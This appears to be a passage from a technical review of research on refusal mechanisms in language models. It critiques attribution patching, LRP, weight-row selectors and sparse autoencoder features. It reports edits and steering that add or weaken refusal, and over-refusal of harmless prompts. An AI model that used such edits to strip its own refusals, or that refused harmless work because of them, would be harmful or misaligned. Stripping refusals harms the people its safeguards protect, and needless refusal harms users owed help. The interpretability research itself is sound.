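*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that suggests such components exist. Siu and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's output and a refusal direction in four models, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. MLP outputs generally pointed towards refusal on both. The outputs of several attention blocks pointed towards it on harmful prompts, but were close to orthogonal or pointed away on harmless ones. (The paper sometimes calls these blocks heads, but each one contains all the attention heads in a layer.) They suggest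 that the MLPs supply a steady refusal signal and that attention adjusts the total according to the content of the request.

If that is right, the MLP blocks resemble neuron D, and the extra contribution from attention might not be enough to produce a refusal without them.

The cosines alone don't establish this. A steady output along the direction could be an offset that later layers subtract, leaving refusal unaffected, and a cosine doesn't measure how large the output is. The direction also comes from a contrast between harmful and benign prompts, so an output that points "towards refusal" may only point towards the average activation on harmful prompts.

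Siu and colleagues' edits are better evidence because they removed the refusal direction from the outputs of selected blocks, which takes away the steady part as well as the part that varies with content. The reduced sets that reproduced most of the full edit's effect contained 45 blocks across the four models. Of these, 32 were MLPs, even though attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the harm contrast. In Qwen3-4B, two of the selected MLP blocks had negative contributions, which would suggest that they work against refusal, but leaving them out made the edit weaker.

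Zeroing the activation could reveal a component of this kind, as it did for neuron D. Replacing the activation with its average over unrelated text could also reveal one, but either method may disrupt the component's other functions.

### Leaving out the early layers

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, combined direct patching with attribution patching. They used three methods to train three base models to refuse: imitating example replies, imitating replies that include safety reasoning, and learning to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. On 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they patched the whole residual stream one layer at a time and kept the five layers with the largest effects. They ran attribution patching only within those layers, then checked the MLP blocks and the five highest-ranked heads by patching them directly.

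They ignore the early layers because these may represent ideas about harm that the model acquired before it learned to refuse. An early component could then affect the refusal margin without being part of the refusal decision. The worry is reasonable, given Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately.

The patching results are compatible with this account but do little to support it. In all but one of the nine trained models, patching had a positive effect from the first layer. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that harm concepts come from pretraining. But the residual stream in the first layers mostly represents the words of the prompt, so replacing it could change the margin regardless of what the model had learned. Patching the base models the same way, or using harmful prompts that the trained models answer, would be more informative.

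The effects peaked in late layers, which is also hard to interpret. By the later layers, the residual stream contains most of what the model has computed about its reply. Replacing it at the last token after the final layer gives exactly the other prompt's margin. A large late effect therefore shows that the decision has reached that point, but the computation behind it could have happened much earlier. Choosing layers by this measure will tend to exclude early layers even if they matter.

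Nguyen and colleagues also steered towards refusal at the layers with the largest normalised harm contrast and, separately, at those with the largest patching effects. The table shows by how many percentage points steering reduced the rate of harmful replies to adversarial prompts.

| Model and training | Layers chosen by contrast | Layers chosen by patching |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, example replies | 8.0 | 4.6 |
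| Gemma, replies with reasoning | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen, example replies | 28.2 | 10.8 |

Adding refusal appeared to work better at the layers picked by contrast than at those picked by patching, which shows that a layer with a large patching effect need not be a good place to steer. The result doesn't show that contrast is the better way to find where a model computes refusal. By the paper's definitions, the vector added at each layer is the contrast divided by the average length of the activations there, so the layers with the largest normalised contrast received the longest vectors. In Qwen, steering at those layers also made accuracy on general-knowledge questions collapse, so some of the apparent safety gain may have come from replies too damaged to be harmful.

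### Where the estimates go wrong

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how much attribution scores differ from the effects found by direct patching. The models had to complete a sentence with the right name, recall a fact or continue a text with a larger number. None of these tasks involves refusal. For the five components with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang divided the average error in the attribution scores by the range of true effects.

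Attribution patching had errors of 7 to 69% on this measure. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its attribution score, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 by that score would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function hardly predicts it. They add a second-order term to the estimate:

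effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The correction can also be split into several steps, with g and H recomputed at each step. The table shows the percentage error for some of the models and tasks tested.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
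|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well when the original estimate is already fairly good. It barely helps on factual recall, and in Pythia a single step doubled the error because the change in activation was too big for the formula. Zhang and Wang say the one-step correction reduces errors on attention heads by 72 to 90%, but only one of the 14 combinations in their main comparison improved by that much.

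The paper also proposes a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimated effects were off by more than half, although only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off. Computing this score requires the same second-order term as the correction, so it isn't a quick first check. Correcting one head takes about one forward and two backward passes, while patching it directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. For a short list of doubtful heads, direct patching seems better.

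The refusal margin measures only how the reply opens, even when a component's effect on it is computed exactly. Cheng and colleagues' method covers positions further into the reply. In Gemma, steering changed the preferred next token at about 40,000 of 154,000 positions, or more than 100 per reply on average. The method weights these positions equally, so a circuit found this way may reflect the wording of a long reply more than the decision to refuse.

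Rankings can also depend on which prompts the researcher uses. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the component rankings in two of the Gemma models had average correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39, compared with 0.63 to 0.93 in the other models. Some behaviour labels were also unstable. Between two runs of one Gemma model under the same settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered.

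Finally, other components may compensate for the one a researcher changes. Siu and colleagues began with a large set of edited blocks and found that leaving out any single block made almost no difference in any of the four models. Individual blocks became important only after the researchers had removed many of the others. A ranking based on single changes to the full set would have given nearly every block a score close to zero.

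Nguyen and colleagues suspect something similar in one of their Gemma models, where steering a single head towards refusal had little effect. They suggest that other heads adjusted in response, which researchers call the hydra effect. Their evidence is that many heads had effects of about the same size, but this would also be true if each head made a small independent contribution. Recording the other heads' activations before and after steering would distinguish the two explanations, because independent contributions would not change.

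## A controlled comparison of neuron selectors

The simplest way to check a ranking is to edit the components at the top or bottom and see what happens. Eswar and colleagues did this for seven "selectors", their term for methods of ranking weight rows. They first tested whether each selector could identify rows that a model doesn't need to predict ordinary text. They then gave five of the selectors the harder task of finding rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests.

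### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Two of the selectors, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), estimate effects on the output. According to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), researchers first used LRP to estimate how much each pixel of an image contributed to a classifier's prediction. LRP works backwards from the model's output score, dividing it among the components of each layer in turn. The shares, or relevances, add up to the same total at every layer, a property that *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls conservation.

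Suppose a component has relevance R and its value is the sum of contributions z₁, z₂, … from the layer below. LRP gives input i the relevance

Rᵢ = R × zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + …),

with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If a refusal margin of 6 is the sum of 8 from one component and −2 from another, their relevances are 8 and −2. If the first component gets three quarters of its value from one row and a quarter from another, those rows receive 6 and 2. A negative relevance means that the component lowers the refusal margin, so it promotes answering.

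In a linear network, zeroing a component lowers the output by exactly its relevance. Transformers aren't linear, partly because attention multiplies quantities. AttnLRP, the variant that Eswar and colleagues use, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores then depend on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

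You et al. also compared attribution scores for the words of a text with the effect of masking each word, using the language model BERT on two sets of film reviews. AttnLRP scores had average correlations of only 0.22 and 0.25 with the effects of masking, and integrated gradients scores had correlations of about zero. Scores for weight rows may be better or worse than these scores for input words, but the results are a good reason to test a selector by zeroing the rows it picks.

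### Rows that a model can do without

Eswar and colleagues ranked all 1.4 million rows in the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, using up to 128 Wikipedia passages. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked rows and measured perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

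The table shows the results for six of the seven selectors. Mean activation is the average absolute value of a row's output. Wanda multiplies the sizes of a row's weights by the typical sizes of its inputs. The combined ranking averages each row's ranks from LRP and integrated gradients. Stability is the rank correlation between the ranking from 8 passages and the ranking from all 128, where 1 means the same order.

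| Selector | Stability | Perplexity, lowest 10% zeroed | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Accuracy, lowest 10% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | – | 10.6 | 10.6 | 67% |
| Combined | 0.945 | 16.2 | 66.1 | 58% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 18.3 | 97.8 | 58% |
| LRP | 0.913 | 219 | 830 | 33% |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 8,689 | 139,874 | 28% |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 20,028 | 360,083 | 28% |
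| Random | – | about 40,000 | 762,286 | 31% |

Mean activation ranks the rows almost identically whether it is computed from 8 passages or 128, but removing the rows it ranks last leaves the model with a perplexity of 139,874. That is worse than guessing uniformly from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A stable ranking shows only that the selector measures something consistently, though researchers sometimes treat it as a sign of reliability. A row's typical output size hardly changes between passages, so a few passages are enough to measure it precisely, but it is a poor indicator of whether the model needs the row.

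The table is less favourable to LRP than the paper's summary, which groups LRP with the other attribution methods. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed the lowest 10% of rows as ranked by LRP, average accuracy on eight standard tests fell to 33%, about the same as after zeroing random rows. When they ranked the rows by integrated gradients instead, average accuracy was 58%.

Much of the advantage of both methods comes from which layers they select. Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows, taking the same number from each layer as LRP had. Perplexity rose to 459, less than when they zeroed the rows LRP selected. LRP had therefore found layers that could spare many rows, but its choices within those layers were worse than random. Integrated gradients did better on this test. Zeroing the rows it selected raised perplexity to 97.8, compared with 1,301 for random rows in the same layers.

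Mean activation sometimes does better than integrated gradients. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while zeroing the 10% ranked lowest by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. The rows with low mean activation may be inactive on text because Gemma-3-12B can also process images. When 15% of rows were zeroed, perplexity rose to 680 with mean activation but only 69 with integrated gradients.

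### Choosing rows that hold back refusal

For the refusal test, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that promote answering on harmful prompts but not on benign ones. Zeroing such rows should make the model refuse more harmful requests while leaving its other replies alone. The procedure for LRP and integrated gradients has four steps:

1. On each prompt, attribute the refusal margin to every row. A negative score means that the row promotes answering.
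2. For each row, average the size of these negative scores over the harmful prompts, counting positive scores as zero. Do the same for the benign prompts.
3. Turn each average into a rank from 0 to 1 within the layer.
4. Subtract the benign rank from the harmful rank, then subtract a penalty for rows that the model needs for ordinary text.

The resulting score is

score = (harmful rank) − (benign rank) − λ × (language-modelling rank),

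where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The edit zeroes the rows with the highest scores. Here are three constructed rows with λ = 0.5.

| Row | Harmful rank | Benign rank | Language-modelling rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| S | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Row P is a good candidate for zeroing. Row Q has the same influence on refusal, but zeroing it would probably damage the model's writing. Row S promotes answering on every kind of prompt, so zeroing it could make the model refuse harmless requests too.

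This still contrasts harmful and benign prompts, but it compares estimated effects on refusal, whereas the harm contrast compares activations. A row like neuron A in the earlier example, which responds strongly to harmful prompts but has no influence on refusal, would have an attribution of zero on both sets of prompts. However, ranking discards the sizes of the effects. If many rows have very small effects, a tiny change in one row's effect can move it past thousands of others.

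The paper also defines the refusal margin in two ways. In the text, the margin is the highest score among tokens that begin a refusal minus the highest score among tokens that begin an answer. In the algorithm, it is the difference between the two average scores. Suppose the refusal tokens score 9, 1 and 1 and the answer tokens all score 6. The first definition gives a margin of 3 and the second about −2.3. Eswar and colleagues generated replies by always picking the highest-scoring token, which would start a refusal here, so the maximum fits their method better. The average spreads the attribution over every listed token, including ones the model would rarely use, so the two definitions could select different rows.

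### The effect on refusal

The prompts came from a dataset that Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built for *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. They took ordinary instructions from Alpaca and had a model rewrite each one to involve hate speech, crime, sexual content, a health consultation or a legal opinion, so each rewritten prompt is paired with its benign original. Eswar and colleagues used 64 such pairs per category to choose rows, and 500 rewritten and 500 original prompts to test the edited models. A trained classifier labelled which replies were refusals.

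In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits chosen by LRP, integrated gradients and the combined ranking raised refusal of hate and crime prompts to 82–95%. The edited models refused at most 8% of the benign prompts. The table gives more detail for the hate edits. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, and GSM8K is a test of arithmetic word problems.

| Selector | Hate prompts refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | GSM8K accuracy |
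|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 48.8% | about 30% | 51.0% |
| LRP | 82.4% | 78% | 29.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.4% | 81% | 23.6% |
| Combined | 84.6% | 83% | 25.5% |
| Random | 38.4% | 46% | 7.7% |
| Mean activation | 12.4% | 19% | 13.5% |

For each attribution method and category, these results are the best of 36 combinations of λ and the number of rows. Eswar and colleagues chose the combination with the most refusals of harmful prompts among those that kept benign refusal and perplexity within set limits. They don't mention using separate prompts to make this choice, so the rates probably make the edits look a little better than they are. They report that neighbouring settings gave rates within about 10 to 20 percentage points of the best one. For the LRP edits on hate, two settings with a stronger penalty came within about one point.

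Neither attribution method was consistently better. On hate prompts in Llama-3.2-1B, integrated gradients produced 92% refusal and LRP 75%. In Qwen3-8B, LRP produced 96% and integrated gradients 91%. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons across the two smallest Llama models, while the two methods were about even in the larger models.

Zeroing the rows with the largest mean activations was meant to install refusal, but it lowered refusal on hate from 48.8% to 12.4%. This drop of 36 percentage points is about as large as the increase from LRP. Eswar and colleagues suggest that the selected rows include some that promote refusal, so zeroing them removes part of what the model needs to refuse. General damage to the model could also explain the drop, since arithmetic accuracy collapsed and zeroing random rows lowered refusal too.

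The baseline ranks rows by the absolute size of their activations, so a row can rank highly because it is very active on every prompt. Eswar and colleagues did not test a selector that ranks rows by the difference between harmful and benign activations, so this result does not show that the harm contrast fails. A test of installing refusal could also miss such a selector's effect, because zeroing the rows with the largest contrasts might reduce refusal. Herring and colleagues reduced refusal by suppressing neurons with large harm contrasts. A fairer test would compare how much each selector's edit changes refusal in either direction, relative to editing random rows in the same layers.

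### Random rows from the same layers

An attribution method might succeed only because it picks the right layers, even if any rows in those layers would work equally well. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of rows in each layer as the LRP edits had, but chose the rows at random. They repeated this layer-matched control three times. The table shows how many harmful prompts the edited models refused.

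| Category | Rows zeroed | LRP | Random, average | Random, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 38.6% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 36.0% |
| Sexual content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

(The LRP figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because Eswar and colleagues scored the edits again. The largest change was on legal prompts, where the rate rose from 48% to 56%.)

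In the control, random edits reduced refusals on hate prompts below the unedited model's 48.8%. Damaging these layers therefore doesn't by itself increase refusal, and LRP's increase must depend on which rows it selected.

However, the gap between LRP and the control overstates how precisely LRP locates refusal. On hate, the LRP-edited model refused 54 percentage points more than the control but only 33 more than the unedited model. The medical result is probably the least informative, although it looks the most impressive. In the language-modelling test, zeroing a random 10% of rows raised the base model's perplexity to about 40,000. A model that damaged would produce nonsense, which a classifier should not label as refusal. Random rows from LRP's layers may do less damage than random rows from the whole model, but the paper reports only refusal rates, not perplexity, for the layer-matched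 edits.

The same problem may affect the hate and crime results. In a separate test, zeroing a random 2% of this model's rows reduced arithmetic accuracy to zero and general-knowledge accuracy to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The LRP edit for hate also zeroed 2% of rows, but reduced general-knowledge accuracy only from 68% to about 60%. A smaller drop is expected because the LRP selection score penalises rows that are important for ordinary text, while random selection does not. The LRP rows therefore differ from the control rows both in their estimated effect on refusal and in how safe they are to remove. Choosing random rows with language-modelling ranks similar to those of the LRP rows would separate these two factors. The sexual-content comparison is probably the cleanest of the existing ones because it removes the fewest rows.

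### Two lists with little in common

LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, but mostly with different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows from each method and found a Jaccard overlap (rows on both lists divided by rows on at least one) of 3 to 6% in every model and category. Because the lists are equally long, about 6 to 11% of each list also appears on the other. On hate prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, each list has about 13,760 rows, and about 1,530 rows are on both, roughly ten times as many as expected by chance.

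Zeroing either set of rows is sufficient to install refusal, but neither set is necessary, so neither list can be read as *the* refusal mechanism. If refusal depended on exactly the rows LRP found, an edit that left most of them untouched shouldn't have worked. Eswar and colleagues likewise claim only that the rows are sufficient and that random rows are not an adequate substitute.

They conclude that refusal is redundant, and connect this with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding of several independent refusal directions. But low overlap doesn't require several mechanisms. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a refusal margin of −4, where twenty rows contribute −1 each and everything else contributes +16. Removing any five of the twenty rows raises the margin to +1, and the model refuses. The twenty rows can be split into four sets of five that share no rows, and removing any one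 set causes refusal, even though the model only adds up twenty similar contributions.

The two methods might also find different stages of one pathway. In Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's top rows for hate were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those from integrated gradients were in the first third. If the early rows send a signal that the late rows pass on, zeroing either group would have a similar effect. The 1,530 shared rows might also account for most of the effect of zeroing either list. Zeroing only those rows, and then only the rows that appear in just one list, would be an easy test.

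Another reason not to treat these rows as the model's refusal mechanism is that the method selects rows that promote *answering*. The model refuses more once they are removed, so those refusals must come from what remains of the model. The experiment therefore identifies rows that hold refusal back on some harmful prompts, but these need not be the rows that produce refusal when the unedited model declines a request.

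### What the edited models refuse

The main drawback is over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. On OR-Bench-Hard, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused about 30% of prompts. After the attribution-based edits, it refused between 57% and 88%, depending on the method and category. Qwen3-8B refused 60% before editing, and LRP edits for crime and sexual content raised its refusal rate to 100%.

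The low refusal rate on the benign test prompts, at most 8% for hate and crime, is therefore misleading on its own. Those prompts are ordinary, unalarming Alpaca instructions. The edited models can tell them apart from requests about hate or crime, but do much worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous, as we would expect if many of the chosen rows respond to an alarming topic rather than to harm. Attribution can filter out rows that don't influence refusal, but it can't correct for a difference in topic between the harmful and benign prompts. Rows that affect refusal on the harmful prompts' topic, whether or not the request is harmful, will still score highly.

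The medical and legal categories are arguably defined by topic alone. Lee and colleagues created them to show that a developer could make a model refuse a chosen subject, and many requests for a health consultation or a legal opinion are harmless. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2.4% of the legal prompts, which may have been the right response. Making the model refuse prompts in these categories also required much larger edits with some methods. With LRP, zeroing 10% of the rows reduced arithmetic accuracy from 51% to zero and general-knowledge accuracy by 45 percentage points. Integrated gradients needed only 1% of the rows and did much less damage. The paper attributes the collapse to the number of rows and not the method, but this is only partly right, because the number of rows needed depended on the method.

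The smaller edits also caused damage. On hate and crime, arithmetic accuracy fell by 22 to 34 percentage points, while perplexity rose by only about 2 to 4 points. Checking perplexity alone would have missed most of the damage.

Eswar and colleagues' main evidence that the edits did more than produce refusal-like openings comes from SorryBench, a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harmful requests. The attribution-based edits scored 76 to 98% on hate and crime, but edits to random rows did better than some of them, scoring 78% on hate and 84% on crime. The evidence is even weaker for medical and legal requests, where every reported SorryBench rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each test used only about ten prompts.

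It would be better to select neurons using closely matched pairs of harmful and benign requests, like the request for passable banknotes and the one for stage money. Testing on new pairs of the same kind would show whether the edited model had become more cautious about harm or only about certain subjects.

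## Choosing sparse autoencoder features for refusal

Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than weight rows, but there are far more of them than neurons or dimensions in the same layer. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B with eight features for every dimension of the residual stream, or about 33,000 features per layer and about a million in the whole model. Even if none of the features in a layer had anything to do with harm, about 33 would differ between harmful and benign prompts by chance at a significance threshold of 0.1%. More prompts would reduce these chance differences but wouldn't remove real differences in topic and phrasing, and an autoencoder of this size has features for many of those.

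### Three rankings of the same features

By the first-order rule from the four-neuron example, changing the activation of a feature with decoder row d by δ changes the refusal margin by about

δ(g·d),

where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the residual stream. Ranking features by activation difference uses only δ. Ranking them by the cosine similarity between d and a refusal direction ignores δ and uses the refusal direction as a stand-in for g. Attribution patching estimates the whole product.

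In this constructed example, a different feature comes first in each ranking. The activation change is a feature's activation on a harmful request minus its activation on a benign one.

| Feature | Activation change | Similarity to refusal direction | Effect on margin per unit | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Code formatting | −2 | 0.02 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Apologies | 0.1 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.2 |
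| Declining requests | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 2 |

The explosives feature has the largest activation change but no effect. The apology feature is most similar to the refusal direction, but its activation hardly differs between the two requests. The code feature is unrelated to refusal, but it has the largest estimated effect because a reply that opens with code doesn't open with "I", which changes the margin. If a researcher keeps the two features most similar to the refusal direction and then ranks them by estimated effect, the feature for declining requests comes first.

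### Filtering by similarity before attribution

Yeo and colleagues use this two-step method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they keep the few features whose decoder rows are most similar to a refusal direction, then rank those features by attribution patching.

Yeo and colleagues added the filter because attribution alone often returned irrelevant features. In Gemma, the top features were often about topics such as creativity or programming syntax. They blame the metric they used for attribution, which compares the probability of "I" as the reply's first token with the probability of the token that would begin an answer. Many features can affect that comparison without affecting whether the model refuses.

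They compared the two-step method with similarity alone, attribution alone and activation difference. In the main test, they weakened the selected features and used a classifier to check whether the models still withheld harmful content. In a second test, they switched the features on for 100 harmless instructions and counted refusals. The two-step method worked well in both models on both tests. Similarity alone worked in Llama but did poorly in Gemma, and attribution alone largely underperformed in the main test.

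The paper shows these results only as charts, but it gives numbers for side effects. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark, after the edits from the main test. The last column shows the average prediction error on Alpaca text, where lower is better.

| Selector | GSM8K, Gemma | GSM8K, Llama | ARC, Gemma | ARC, Llama | Error, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 62.2% | 83.7% | 73.7% | 81.7% | 0.291 |
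| Activation difference | 23.2% | 82.8% | 63.1% | 78.9% | 1.012 |
| Similarity | 57.6% | 84.3% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 0.321 |
| Attribution | 60.0% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 79.2% | 0.353 |
| Similarity, then attribution | 60.1% | 84.2% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 0.310 |

Selecting features by activation difference did by far the most damage in Gemma, lowering the GSM8K score by 39 percentage points. In Llama, it did about as well as the other selectors. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the selectors generally did better in Llama because its autoencoder controls sparsity more tightly, so fewer irrelevant features activate.

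The two-step method had the smallest drop in accuracy only for Gemma on GSM8K, by 0.1 percentage points. The paper claims it did so everywhere except Llama on ARC, but attribution alone was slightly better in the other three columns. An edit that barely affects refusal may also do little damage to accuracy, so these figures mean little without the main result.

The gain from combining the methods is also hard to interpret. When Yeo and colleagues used similarity alone, they ranked the features of all layers together, and they think this concentrated the selected features around the layer that supplied the refusal direction. The two-step method starts with the same number of features from every layer. Its advantage over similarity alone could come from spreading the selection across layers, from attribution, or from both. Selecting the most similar features from each layer, without attribution,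 would separate these explanations.

The advantage over attribution alone is better evidence that a correlational filter can improve a causal score. The score measured an effect on one token, and the filter removed features that affected that token for unrelated reasons. But the filter probably already contains some causal information, because the researchers picked the best refusal direction from a sweep over layers. They also used that direction for attribution, replacing each activation with its value after removing the direction. Of the four selectors, only activation difference didn't use the direction. The researchers chose features on the same prompts they used for the main test, so the comparison doesn't show which selector would generalise best.

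### Harm features that resemble the refusal direction

The similarity filter doesn't separate harm from refusal. Yeo and colleagues selected features for seven categories of harmful request. They treated the features common to all seven (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal features and the rest as harm features. The refusal features had an average cosine of 0.23 with the refusal direction, only slightly higher than the harm features' average of 0.19.

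Weakening the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Weakening 100 times as many random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This suggests that harm features help to activate refusal features, as the infectious-disease feature in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* seemed to do. The control is weaker than it looks, because the edit multiplied activations by a constant, which doesn't change inactive features, and most features are inactive on any one prompt.

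The two groups may also be misnamed. A feature for danger in general would be common to all seven categories without representing refusal. Automatic descriptions of the refusal features don't settle whether they represent refusal. Several mention caution or approval, which would fit, but one in Llama mentions advertising and another mentions violence and the consequences of conflict.

The dictionary may also be a poor fit and lack features relevant to refusal, which researchers then can't select however good their ranking is. Yeo and colleagues used autoencoders trained on base models. In Gemma, the reconstructed refusal direction had a cosine of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 after the autoencoder received further training on chat data.

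### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. They give each feature an input score and an output score, and find that few features score highly on both. Excluding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

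A feature can score highly on one and not the other because its encoder determines when it is active and its decoder determines what it adds. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the label describes only when the feature is active. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested whether such labels also predict the effects of steering. Their features concern how a model talks about itself rather than refusal, but the two overlap because lists of refusal phrases often include "As an AI".

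One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled an AI self-disclaimer because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The model was then steered along the feature's decoder direction while being asked about its own nature. The table shows how many of 96 replies at each steering strength contained a disclaimer.

| Steering | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
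| Strongly away from the feature | 3.1% |
| Away from the feature | 72.9% |
| None | 87.5% |
| Towards the feature | 34.4% |
| Strongly towards the feature | 0% |

Strengthening the feature made disclaimers rarer, though they should have stayed common if the label described the feature's effect. The model wrote instead about being deep in contemplation, and much of this text was damaged. With moderate strengthening, only 12 of 96 replies avoided repeating phrases and kept a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. The usual check for degenerate text flagged none of the damaged replies, because it tests for very short replies and repeated single words or characters.

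Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got cleaner text when they steered away from a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B, with nearly nine in ten replies remaining intact. The share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Suppressing the feature should reduce disclaimers if the label is right, so only the change to "we" is surprising. The Gemma result is therefore a weaker challenge to the label than the Qwen result, although its text is better.

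The researchers don't claim that most labels fail. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no other convincing case of a failed label, but Qwen's text deteriorated so quickly under steering that the screen could easily have missed some. A feature for humans creating art behaved much as expected. Philosophical vocabulary appeared in 0% of replies when the feature was strongly suppressed and in 98.6% when it was moderately strengthened.

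### Random directions and random features

Any large change to a model's activations can disrupt the model, so a steering result needs a control of the same size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together and found that 7 of 72 replies, including recipes, kept their structure but filled it with meaningless codes. With 50 random directions, scaled to distort the residual stream by nearly the same amount, this happened in 6 of 2,400 replies. In Gemma, strengthening three features together made 58.3% of replies to ordinary requests degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random directions of matched size.

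Random directions may therefore be too weak a control, since moving along real features can do more damage than moving the same distance in an arbitrary direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried five other sets of three Qwen features, chosen because they were active on ordinary requests but unrelated to the model's talk about itself. None of the 360 replies contained the codes, so the codes were specific to the original three features. But all five sets produced degenerate replies, at rates from 8.3% to 54.2%, compared with 4.2% for the original set.

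He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether steering with a feature could induce refusal, using a random feature as the control. They trained autoencoders on the chat versions of Qwen3 rather than the base versions. To find a refusal feature, they took a harmful request and a refusal in reply, and looked for features that activated often and strongly on the refusal's tokens. They then steered along the chosen feature's decoder direction. The table shows some of the refusal rates. Arditi and colleagues compiled the mixed set.

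| Model and prompts | No steering | Random feature | Chosen feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mixed set, harmful | 41.7% | 0.3% | 66.7% |
| 1.7B, mixed set, harmless | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| 4B, mixed set, harmful | 76.0% | 1.2% | 93.0% |
| 4B, mixed set, harmless | 0.8% | 4.3% | 28.5% |
| 4B, XSTest, unsafe | 68.5% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| 4B, XSTest, safe | 3.2% | 3.1% | 51.6% |

The chosen feature clearly promotes refusal, but on XSTest it raised the 4B model's refusals of safe prompts by 48 percentage points and of unsafe prompts by only 26. He and colleagues wanted the models to refuse everything, so over-refusal counts as success by their standard, but it also means the result doesn't show that the feature improves judgment about harm.

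The random feature almost eliminated refusals of harmful prompts. He et al. take this as confirmation that the choice of feature is critical. It is, but the result also suggests that steering at this strength can change refusal whatever the feature represents. Part of the drop may come from scoring the replies by phrase matching, which would count meaningless text as an answer. Comparing the chosen feature with several active features at the same strength, and reading some of the replies, would give a better estimate of its specific effect.

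### A feature that writes the opening word

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, examined the features behind another kind of refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, knowledge abstention, in which the model declines to answer factual questions. Whether the same features affect safety refusals is untested. All 147 abstentions concerned events after the model's stated training cutoff, and nearly all began with "As of my knowledge cutoff" or a similar phrase.

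Kazei first found a direction that separated questions on which the model abstained from those it answered wrongly. He then ranked the 32,768 features of an autoencoder in three ways:

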